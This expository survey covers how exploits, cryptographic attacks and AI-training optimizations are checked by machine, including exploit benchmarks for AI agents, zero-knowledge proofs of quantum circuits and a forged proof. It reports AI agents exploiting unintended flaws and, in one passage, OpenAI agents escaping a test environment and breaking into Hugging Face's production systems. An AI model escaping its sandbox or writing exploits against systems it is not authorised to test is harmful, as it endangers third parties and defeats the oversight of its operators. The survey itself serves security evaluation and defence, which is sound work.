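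A computer can confirm that an exploit works by running it, so researchers can test how well AI systems write exploits without human graders. Grading is especially simple for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues released SCONE-bench, a benchmark built from 405 smart contracts that attackers stole from between 2020 and 2025.

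For each contract, the test software makes a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a fixed moment. It gives an AI agent a million units of the chain's currency and up to an hour to write an attack script. It then runs the script, and the agent passes if its balance has risen by at least 0.1 units. The threshold stops agents from passing with tiny arbitrage trades, which profit from price differences between exchanges. The check measures only the gain, so a large enough arbitrage trade would pass even though it steals nothing.

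Ten AI models, with eight attempts each, together produced working attacks on 207 of the 405 contracts, worth 550 million dollars in simulated funds. The models might have read about some of the original thefts during training. Of the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together successfully attacked 19, about 56 per cent, and took up to 4.6 million dollars. Two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of that value.

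Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth 3,694 dollars in all. GPT-5's run cost 3,476 dollars, which left an average profit of 109 dollars per exploit. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about 1,000 dollars.

Conventional software has no balance that would show whether an exploit worked, so *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) hides a freshly generated secret, called a flag, where an agent can reach it only by running code with privileges it should not have. The benchmark contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary applications and libraries, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the bug and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. An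 AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to decide whether the agent used the intended bug.

| Model | Captured the flag | Used the intended bug | Still succeeded with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

The first two columns of numbers differ because agents often broke in through a flaw other than the intended one, sometimes after concluding that the intended one was unusable. Capturing the flag proves that the agent gained access, but not how. The last column shows the results of repeating the successful attacks with standard defences enabled. Most of the exploits that worked against an undefended copy failed against a defended one, so a certificate depends heavily on the setting in which the check ran.

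The judge is the least dependable part of the procedure. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 attempts. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched the experts on all 58, while one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two. Only the Claude judge graded the two Claude models in the table, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high. Wang and colleagues ran the main experiments with the companies' safety filters off. When they restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

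*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code, and tests each step with a fixed procedure rather than an AI judge. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory it should not reach, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The number changes on every run, so an agent cannot pass by memorising or printing an expected answer. The grader also uses its own untouched copy of the target, so the agent cannot affect the result by changing its working copy.

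Lee and Brumley applied this to 41 bugs in V8 with all the usual defences on, and gave each agent the developers' fix to help it understand the bug. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, reached arbitrary code execution on 18 bugs. Of the eight public models tested, only GPT-5.5 did so, and only on one bug. The design is more repeatable than ExploitGym's and harder to cheat, but it covers a single program.

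These scores were soon out of date. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that the leading models were becoming too capable for the benchmarks built to measure them. *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview, a security model built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and released on 27 November, scored 211 on ExploitGym. That was well above the best score in May but only placed the model among the top seven. Models have more room to improve on BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), a small independent benchmark of 100 simulated web services. Agents receive no source code and must prove all four stages of an attack to solve a task. The leader in late November, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22.

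Checking an exploit by running it is safe only if the copy of the target is isolated. According to 机器之心, several OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a security evaluation in July 2026, operated on the open internet for nine days and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The check as a training signal

Developers can also use a procedure that grades exploits to train a model to write them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The method works best when the reward takes little compute and is accurate, because a faulty reward trains the model to take advantage of the fault.

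*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on an AI model, describes training of this kind. The model receives a project and a description of a bug, and has to construct an input that triggers that bug. The developers check the input by comparing the type and location of the crash with those in a reference report for the bug. Detecting a crash is not enough, since a large C or C++ project may have dozens that are easy to trigger. The comparison always gives the same verdict on the same input, which an AI judge did not.

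*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) tests such a reward. The researchers trained a model to gain administrator rights on automatically generated Linux machines, first by having it imitate examples and then by rewarding success. On machines held back from training, the success rate within 20 rounds rose from 76 per cent to 88 per cent. Small bonuses for speed or low cost brought it to 90 per cent, but with 100 test runs per model, a difference of two points could easily be chance. With further training, success stayed high on the training machines but fell on the held-back ones, ending at 83 per cent for the model with the plain reward. A perfect check does not prevent this, because the model can learn the peculiarities of its practice targets, so developers need a large and varied supply of them. BB Arena already sells its simulated services for AI training.

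Defensive work can have a reward as dependable as the one for exploits if the task is to prove a safety theorem, but someone has to write each theorem first. To reward an exploit, it is enough to check whether it recovered a hidden flag or increased a balance.

### What maintainers gain

The same checks help people who repair software. Vanegue notes that a single testing tool found more than 3,000 bugs in the Linux kernel in two years, and the kernel's maintainers have to decide which to fix first. A working exploit shows that a bug is serious, and Dullien found that experts are often wrong about whether one is. An exploit also persuades developers, who often need a proof of vulnerability before an error makes sense to them, according to Vanegue's *Bi-Abductive Adversarial Program Synthesis*. After writing a fix, they can rerun the exploit to confirm that it fails.

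That last test shows only that one input no longer works. A nearby flaw may give the attacker another route, as the agents in ExploitGym often found. Even so, AI systems may be better at repair than at attack. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards of between 10 and 30,485 dollars. OpenAI's Codex CLI fixed 90 per cent of them and exploited 32.5 per cent, while Claude Code fixed 87.5 per cent and exploited 57.5 per cent. Three other agents were about equally good at both, so the advantage may come as much from the software around the model as from the model itself.

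Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench partly so that developers could attack their own contracts before releasing them. They acknowledged that criminals could use it too, but argued that criminals already had enough financial incentive to build such tools themselves. A testing tool could be restricted to systems its user has permission to test, but the restriction would not apply to an exploit copied out of the tool.

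A fix can also help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was and open-source projects often publish it in their code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee (2026) found that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

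## Attacks on cryptography, published and withheld

Nobody has built a large quantum computer, so researchers can't test attacks that need one by running them. They have to prove that such an attack would work and calculate the resources it would need. In 2026 Anthropic and Google each announced an attack of this kind. Anthropic published its attack in full, with machine-checked proofs, while Google withheld its attack and published proofs that it had one.

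Both attacks concern public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key over an open network and sign messages so that others can check who sent them. Each public-key system depends on a mathematical problem that its users assume nobody can solve. Shor's quantum algorithm solves the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most widely used systems. NIST, the US agency that sets standards for civilian cryptography, has therefore standardised replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on lattice problems, the family that Anthropic's attack targets.

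### How a lattice hides a secret

Lattice cryptography hides a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 2 and 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The sum 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 is 26, which leaves 9. The owner publishes the coefficients 3 and 4 with the result 10, which is off by one, along with more equations that contain small errors. Without the errors, two such equations would reveal both numbers. With errors and several hundred unknowns, nobody knows a feasible way to recover the secret. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors and can restate it as a search for the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

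The coefficients take up a lot of space, so ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose coefficients come in 256-by-256 blocks. Each row of a block is a shifted copy of the one above it, with a change of sign for the number that wraps around, so the 256 numbers in the first row determine all 65,536 in the block. The degree, n, is the width of a block, and the rank, k, is the number of secret blocks of unknowns. ML-KEM comes in three strengths, with k equal to 2, 3 or 4 and n fixed at 256.

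The pattern that allows this saving might also help an attacker. Ryan (2026), of the security company Trail of Bits, explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore the pattern and treat a structured lattice as generic.

### What Anthropic proved

Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November, with proofs in Lean. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company used unreleased Claude models. One paper contains the attack, and the other three support the security of other lattice systems.

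The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of learning with errors. Ignoring smaller factors, its running time is n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank k. For a fixed rank, this is at most n^(c · log n) for some constant c, which is called quasi-polynomial growth. It eventually overtakes any fixed power of n, such as n³, but is far slower than exponential growth such as 2ⁿ, which is roughly what cryptographers had expected an attacker to face.

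This growth rate does not determine how many steps an attack on a real key takes. With logarithms to base 2, n^(c · log n) equals 2^(c · (log n)²), so at n = 256 the attack takes 2^(64c) steps, a number that depends entirely on c. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 16 and that the best older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps. The new attack is then slower at n = 256, with 2^1024 steps against 2^128, and at n = 4,096, with 2^2304 against 2^2048. It is faster at n = 8,192, with 2^2704 against 2^4096.

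The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, used AI models to help estimate how many operations the attack would need. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the number for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA far above 2^1000 quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. The smallest version of ML-KEM is designed to be about as hard to break as a cipher with 2^128 possible keys, so the new attack is vastly slower than the attacks its designers had already allowed for.

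Larger keys do not help the attacker either. The speed-up appears as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which increases the exponent in the running time.

The Lean proofs cover the theorem about growth but not the estimate for real keys, which matters to anyone who uses ML-KEM. CIRG expects that estimate to change. The panel thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, but considers it an open question whether they will make the standards easier to break. Ryan adds that the modulus and the size of the errors also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

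### How reviewers and NIST responded

Anthropic showed the results to several of the cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and CIRG's assessment appeared on the same day as the papers. The reviewers could spend those two weeks mostly on what the theorem meant for real systems, because a machine had already checked the proofs. By contrast, when Daniel Simon announced an even faster quantum algorithm for lattice problems in August, three researchers had to work out whether it was correct. They proved that the algorithm could not solve the problem it was meant for, so no repair to Simon's argument could make it work, as *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts.

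CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, since their existing systems need far fewer quantum resources to break. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, and hybrids that combine schemes based on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. Ryan advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, arguing that a hurried change of keys or algorithms is more likely to expose their data than the attack is. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to move to them faster.

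The companion papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but have no pattern for an attacker to exploit. CIRG treats the papers as meaningful evidence for the security of mainstream systems of that type. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. This is weaker evidence than a theorem, because a failed search produces no proof for a checker to verify, and its value depends on how hard the searchers tried. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to report what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

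Publishing gives attackers a starting point too, but they gain little from an algorithm that is useless at real key sizes and needs a machine that does not exist. Cryptographers gain more, because they need the details to find out how far the attack can be extended. Deciding whether to publish is harder when an attack would be practical as soon as someone built the machine, and Google thought it had found such an attack.

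### Proving something without showing it

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. The starting point G is public. A user picks a secret number k and publishes K = kG, the sum of k copies of G. A computer can calculate K from k quickly by repeated doubling, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover k from K when k has 256 bits. Anyone who recovered k could forge the user's signature.

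The same arithmetic gives a simple example of a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that she knows the secret number k behind K, without telling him what it is. They repeat the following round:

1. Alice picks a random number r and sends Bob the point R = rG.
2. Bob tosses a coin. On heads he asks for r, and on tails he asks for r + k.
3. Bob checks the answer. On heads, r times G should equal R. On tails, r + k times G should equal R + K.

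An impostor who does not know k can prepare for either question but not both, because anyone who could answer both could subtract one answer from the other to get k. The impostor fails half the time in each round and survives twenty rounds less than once in a million attempts. Bob learns nothing about k, because each answer looks random and he never gets both answers for the same R.

This version convinces only Bob, because an outsider cannot tell whether he and Alice agreed on the coin tosses beforehand. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the need for Bob. Alice runs all her random points through a hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable fingerprint, and reads the coin tosses off the result. Changing any point changes the tosses. She can keep trying new points until the tosses suit her, so the proof needs more rounds, and 128 are enough to make this infeasible. Anyone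 can check the finished proof at any time.

Cryptographers have extended the idea to any secret that a computer can check, including an input that breaks a program.

### Proofs about software flaws

Someone who discovers a serious software flaw can either publish it, which endangers users, or tell only the software's maker, who may ignore it. Cuéllar and colleagues built Cheesecloth for this situation. It turns a public program and a secret exploit into a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the program can go wrong but keeps the exploit secret. They tested it on three flaws, found in the Game Boy Advance graphics converter GRIT, the video software FFmpeg, and the encryption library OpenSSL. The OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory.

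| Program | Steps in the failing run | Time to prove | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

Heartbleed was the hardest to express, because a server that leaks data does not crash or break a rule of the processor. Cuéllar and colleagues labelled each password with the connection it arrived on, then proved that the server sent a labelled password out on a different connection. Security tools often use such labels to warn that a program might leak. Here the leak must be certain, so the labels change to "unknown" whenever the program does something that might have scrambled the secret.

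The person checking the Heartbleed proof learns an upper limit on the length of the run and something about the types of instruction involved. The proof does not directly reveal that the flaw concerns heartbeat requests, the messages that keep a connection open and gave Heartbleed its name. The software's maker would still need the details to repair the flaw, but could no longer dismiss the report as unfounded.

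All three flaws were already public, and programmers had fixed them years earlier. The proofs also worked like the exchange between Alice and Bob, so they convinced only the party taking part. Google's 2026 proofs concerned a new attack, and anyone could check them.

### What Google proved

Shor's algorithm breaks an elliptic-curve key by performing a long series of point additions on a quantum computer. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced in March that they had found a much more efficient way to do this for secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. They measured efficiency by the number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates required. A logical qubit is a reliable unit of quantum memory that engineers would build from hundreds of unreliable physical ones. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two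 others are both 1, and the number of these gates largely determines how long the attack takes.

The team made two versions of its circuit, one with fewer qubits and the other with fewer gates. The zero-knowledge proofs cover a single point addition, and the team calculated the resources needed for the whole attack from that.

| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
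| One point addition (proved): logical qubits | at most 1,175 | at most 1,425 |
| One point addition (proved): Toffoli gates | at most 2.7 million | at most 2.1 million |
| Whole attack (calculated): logical qubits | at most 1,200 | at most 1,450 |
| Whole attack (calculated): Toffoli gates | at most 90 million | at most 70 million |

The calculation uses published techniques. For a 256-bit key, Shor's algorithm needs 2 × 256 = 512 conditional additions. Grouping them sixteen at a time requires 16 more qubits and leaves 32 larger additions, each of which looks up a point in a table of 2^16 entries. The attacker can replace the first addition with a lookup and skip the last three with some extra work on an ordinary computer, which leaves 28. The table lookups add 3 × 2^16, or about 200,000, gates to each addition. For the version with fewer qubits, 28 × 2.9 million gives about 81 million gates,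 and the other version comes to about 64 million. Both totals are within the published limits.

To produce the proofs, the team wrote a program that takes the secret circuit as input. The program publishes a hash of the circuit, which commits the team to that circuit without revealing it. It then simulates the circuit on 9,024 pairs of points, compares each result with the correct sum, and checks that the circuit stays within the limits on qubits, Toffoli gates and total operations. An ordinary computer can run the simulation because the team used a restricted kind of circuit. The team ran the program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that proves how a program ran without revealing its input. This generated a proof that the program had finished without an error.

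The program derives the test inputs from the circuit itself, as Alice derives her coin tosses from her points, so the team could not choose easy ones. If a circuit gave the wrong answer on more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130. The proofs thus establish that the circuit is right on at least 99 per cent of inputs, but not that it is always right. That is enough for an attacker, because an error on 1 per cent of inputs makes Shor's algorithm fail at most 1 per cent of the time.

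The estimates that attracted the most attention depend on assumptions about hardware that the proofs do not cover. Babbush and colleagues calculated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, roughly a twentieth of the best earlier estimate, if one operation in a thousand goes wrong and the control electronics react within 10 microseconds. The attack would take 18 or 23 minutes, depending on the version, but an attacker could do half of the work before seeing the victim's key, leaving 9 or 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to forge a replacement before the original went through.

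### A false proof that the program accepted

About two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a proof with better figures than either of Google's. The proof passed Google's verification, but Trail of Bits had no circuit that achieved those figures.

| Resources for one point addition | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits' false proof |
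|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

Ryan forged the proof by exploiting bugs in the program that tested and measured the circuit. One bug made the program miss Toffoli gates, though the forged circuit used nearly six million. Another let the circuit erase information in a way that a quantum computer cannot. A count of zero Toffoli gates would make any specialist suspicious, but Ryan could have reported any number, and outsiders could not have told such a proof from a genuine one.

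The zero-knowledge software worked correctly throughout. It proved that Google's program had accepted some secret input, which was true. But that program was in effect the specification, and it was wrong in the same way as a sorting specification that accepts an empty list as output. A reader can look at a sorting routine and notice that it does nothing, but because the circuit is secret, only the people who hold it can see whether it makes sense.

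Google has since fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Ryan found them because Google had released the program and good instructions for using it. That openness is part of why keeping the circuit secret was tolerable.

Bugs can also occur a level lower, in the virtual machine that generates the proofs. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, tested six such machines that companies already use. Each one translates a program's run into a large set of equations, and a missing equation can let a dishonest user prove a run that never happened. In one machine, a missing check let an addition use the wrong number. The researchers found 14 previously unknown bugs, which the developers have since fixed. Their tool found 25 of 37 known bugs, while the best earlier tool found 5, so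 other bugs probably remain.

### Two months of secrecy

On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) published his own circuits in full in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) compares the two designs for a single addition. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports that an open online challenge that followed Google's paper went further.

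| Circuit for one point addition | Published | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Circuit public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | March | 1,175 | 2.7 million | no |
| Google, fewer gates | March | 1,425 | 2.1 million | no |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million | yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | June | 1,446 | 1.9 million | yes |
| *ECDSA.Fail* | September | 1,162 | 1.7 million | yes |

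Schrottenloher's version with fewer gates needs about 58 million Toffoli gates for the whole attack, and Google's needs about 64 million. His work also gave outsiders a reason, independent of Google's software, to believe Google's figures.

The table does not show exactly how much the later circuits improve on Google's. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), which describes a circuit with 1,419 qubits and 1.36 million gates, cautions that Google published upper limits and never disclosed its actual qubit and gate counts. Groups also count gates differently and tolerate different error rates.

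AI systems are now used in this search. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) had language models propose circuits and an independent program check and score them, much like the automatic checks used to train models to write exploits. The models' circuits beat the best known ones on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, the models found a new design for modular inversion, the equivalent of division in this arithmetic, which has usually required more resources than any other part of a point addition. Circuits are harder to keep secret when AI systems can search for better ones using automatic scoring.

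### Whether Google was right to withhold

Google justified its choice mainly by how long a fix would take. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026), Google researchers Babbush and Neven appeal to the usual practice for software flaws, in which the finder waits for a repair before publishing the details. Changing the cryptography of a whole currency takes much longer than repairing a program, and some coins can never move to a new system because their owners have lost the keys. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins secured by an old type of lock that leaves the public key exposed.

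Babbush and Neven also thought complete silence would be dangerous. People who overestimate the resources an attack needs may postpone their defences. An unsupported claim that an attack needs few resources could frighten investors and harm a currency even if no attack takes place. A zero-knowledge proof seemed to solve both problems because it let defenders check the resource estimate without revealing the method to attackers. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to do the same.

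Craig Gidney, who had found the cheaper method a year earlier and is one of the paper's authors, now disagrees. In Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, he writes that the team did not expect the secret to survive the year. Its own earlier paper on a different quantum algorithm had described the key idea for cheaper multiplication, and Schrottenloher had read it. Gidney gives three reasons to expect the same result elsewhere:

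- Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on such a problem a hundredfold.
- Knowing that a solution exists can be most of the help a researcher needs. George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics as a student because he had mistaken them for homework.
- The proof identifies the people who know the secret, and someone may threaten or hurt them to get it. Gidney considers this decisive in a world where quantum computers can already run the attack.

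The second reason applies to any zero-knowledge proof of a dangerous capability, because the statement being proved itself reveals information. Google's proofs disclosed the target figures and two features of the design, although both features were common in earlier work. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case for proofs that a secret system meets a public specification. If only one system fits the specification, anyone can in principle reconstruct that system, however good the cryptography is.

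Trail of Bits adds that a proof cannot replace eventual publication. Defenders also use the technical details, and other researchers cannot easily build on a result they cannot see.

Gidney has the stronger argument about quantum circuits. The secret lasted two months, while Google's own target for finishing its move to post-quantum cryptography is 2029. Nobody could have run the circuits during those months, so withholding them prevented no attack. His case rests on a secret that earlier papers had partly revealed, and an idea unlike anything published might stay secret longer. But secrecy would have to last for years to be useful, while several groups and their AI systems were looking for the same idea.

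The finder of an ordinary software flaw such as Heartbleed needs to keep it secret only until the maker has released a fix and users have installed it, which may take weeks. A proof that persuades a reluctant maker to start sooner could be worth the attention it attracts.

### Discoveries disclosed only to governments

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a joint statement that the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and two other US cybersecurity offices issued two days after Anthropic released its lattice papers. According to the statement, AI companies had privately told the government of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

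The agencies did not identify the affected systems or publish a proof. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement of confidence appears to cover only the published lattice work. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it received a briefing, advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the announcements.

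Soghoian worries most that frightened organisations will replace their cryptography in a hurry, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, and break important systems. He understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

If the discovery is an attack that existing computers can complete, its finders could prove it without Google's machinery. They could take a public key whose secret number nobody knows, such as a point on the curve computed from the text of that day's newspaper, and produce a valid signature for it. That would show which curve is affected and end much of the guessing. But hostile governments and criminal groups would also learn that the problem can be solved, while much of the internet still depends on elliptic-curve cryptography.

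## Proved optimizations that speed up AI development

An optimization makes a program use fewer computing resources without changing its results. Unlike an exploit or an attack on a cipher, it harms no one directly. The worry about optimizing the software that trains AI is that powerful AI may arrive sooner and that anyone who wants to train a harmful model can do it for less money.

### The old program as the specification

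The specification of an optimization has two parts:

- For every input x, new(x) = old(x).
- For every input x, running new on x costs less than running old on x.

Verifying an optimization means proving that the new program gives the same output as the old one for every input. Someone who verifies a sorting routine has to write down what sorting means, but here the old program already defines the right answer, so any bug in it carries over to the new one. Developers may prove that the outputs match, but they usually measure the speedup, because it depends on the chip and the size of the data.

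Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, including the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Programmers call an array of numbers a tensor, so a list is a tensor with one axis and a table is a tensor with two. A kernel is a small program that carries out a tensor operation, such as this multiplication, on a chip.

Kothari, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Axon*, describe a system that searches for faster kernels for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. One of its optimizations concerns a common step in language models, which scales each row i of a table X by a factor r_i and then multiplies the result by a table of weights W. Axon does the scaling last. The entry in row i and column j stays the same:

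Σ_k (X_ik × r_i) × W_kj = r_i × Σ_k (X_ik × W_kj)

The factor r_i is the same for every k, so it can move outside the sum. For a row (1, 2), a factor of 3 and a column (4, 5), scaling the row first gives 3 × 4 + 6 × 5 = 42, and scaling the dot product afterward gives 3 × 14 = 42.

The new order can be faster because the chip calculates r_i from the whole row, and its matrix unit no longer has to wait for the result. The equation doesn't show this, so Axon runs its candidate kernels on the chip and keeps the fastest. For this step, its kernels outperformed those of Amazon's own compiler by an average of 11 per cent over 27 sizes, with gains of 0 to 47 per cent. Some of the gain came from other choices, such as how to divide the data.

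### A rule for tensors of every size

Compilers, the programs that translate code for a chip, apply many optimization rules automatically, so one wrong rule can introduce errors into many programs. In *TensorRight*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) aimed to prove the 175 rules in one part of XLA, a compiler that several leading AI frameworks use. Each rule has to hold for tensors with any number of axes of any length.

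Checking small cases is not enough to show that an optimization is correct. For example, a rule might replace "keep the first half of every axis" with "keep every second position on every axis", where the program then zeroes each entry whose position, counting from 0, is at least 1 on all axes. On the list (a, b, c, d), the original step keeps (a, b) and the replacement keeps (a, c), and both become (a, 0). On a four-by-four table, the original keeps rows and columns 0 and 1, while the replacement keeps rows and columns 0 and 2. The program then zeroes only the bottom-right entry of each result, so the top-right and bottom-left entries can differ.

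TensorRight works out how many axes it has to check to prove a rule for any number of axes. Another rule replaces adding l₁ zeros and then l₂ zeros at the start of each axis with adding l₁ + l₂ zeros at once. Two tests determine whether an entry is padding. The first checks that its position is at least l₂ on every axis, and the second checks that it is at least l₁ + l₂ on every axis. A test fails if the position is too small on even one axis. If the rule went wrong for a tensor with many axes, it would therefore also go wrong for one with two, because one could keep an axis that makes each failed test fail and drop others until two remained. Proofs for one and two axes therefore cover any number, and an automatic solver handles those cases for axes of any length.

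TensorRight proved 115 of the 175 rules, 108 of them in under a second each. It could not express the 29 rules that change a tensor's layout. One XLA rule had an unnecessary restriction because its programmers found the general case too hard, writing in the code that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved the general version, so a proof can let engineers use an optimization they had avoided as too risky.

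Large training runs also divide each calculation among many chips. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) applies the same idea by proving that the distributed calculation matches the one-chip version. The proof does not cover rounding errors or faulty hardware.

### Rounding

TensorRight and Axon treat the entries of a tensor as exact real numbers, but chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Reordering a sum can change the answer, so the specification has to allow a small difference:

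For every input x, |new(x) − old(x)| ≤ ε(x).

The tolerance ε can come from a proof. *DTX* (2026), which describes a training chip design, gives the standard error bounds for adding K numbers. Let u be the largest relative error of one rounding and S the sum of the numbers' absolute values. Adding the numbers one at a time gives an error of at most about (K − 1) × u × S. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pairs, and so on gives at most log₂ K × u × S when K is a power of two. For 1,024 numbers the bounds are 1,023 and 10 times u × S, so the two results may differ by up to 1,033 times u × S. A specification that required the results to be equal would reject the paired method, although it has the smaller error bound.

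Proofs about rounding are slow. Kothari and colleagues' solver confirmed the row-scaling rule in 0.15 seconds for real numbers but took 247.75 seconds for floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that chips use. Axon therefore proves its rules for real numbers and tests the finished kernels on random inputs, with relative and absolute error tolerances of 0.0001. *TAO* (2025) warns that a proof for real numbers can certify a network that fails when a chip rounds.

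In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) required exact equality and reasoned directly about the rounded numbers. Their system rejected one AI-written kernel because it returned −0 where the original returned +0. Claude Opus 5 eventually proved equality for all 30 kernels in their experiment, and the system confirmed memory and thread safety for 23. Speed was not their aim, and requiring exact equality rules out many reorderings that make programs faster.

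### What AlphaEvolve proved, tested and measured

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models write programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and the models base new attempts on the best ones. Different kinds of evidence support the system's results.

| Result | Evidence that it is correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 tables of complex numbers | An algebraic identity that anyone can check by expanding it | 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method took 49 |
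| Arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips | Had to pass "robust verification methods", which Google DeepMind does not name | Fewer bits in the circuit |
| Matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini | No proof announced | Kernel 23 per cent faster, training time down 1 per cent |
| FlashAttention kernel | No proof announced | Up to 32.5 per cent faster |
| Scheduling of data-centre jobs | Performance in use for over a year | 0.7 per cent of computing capacity recovered |

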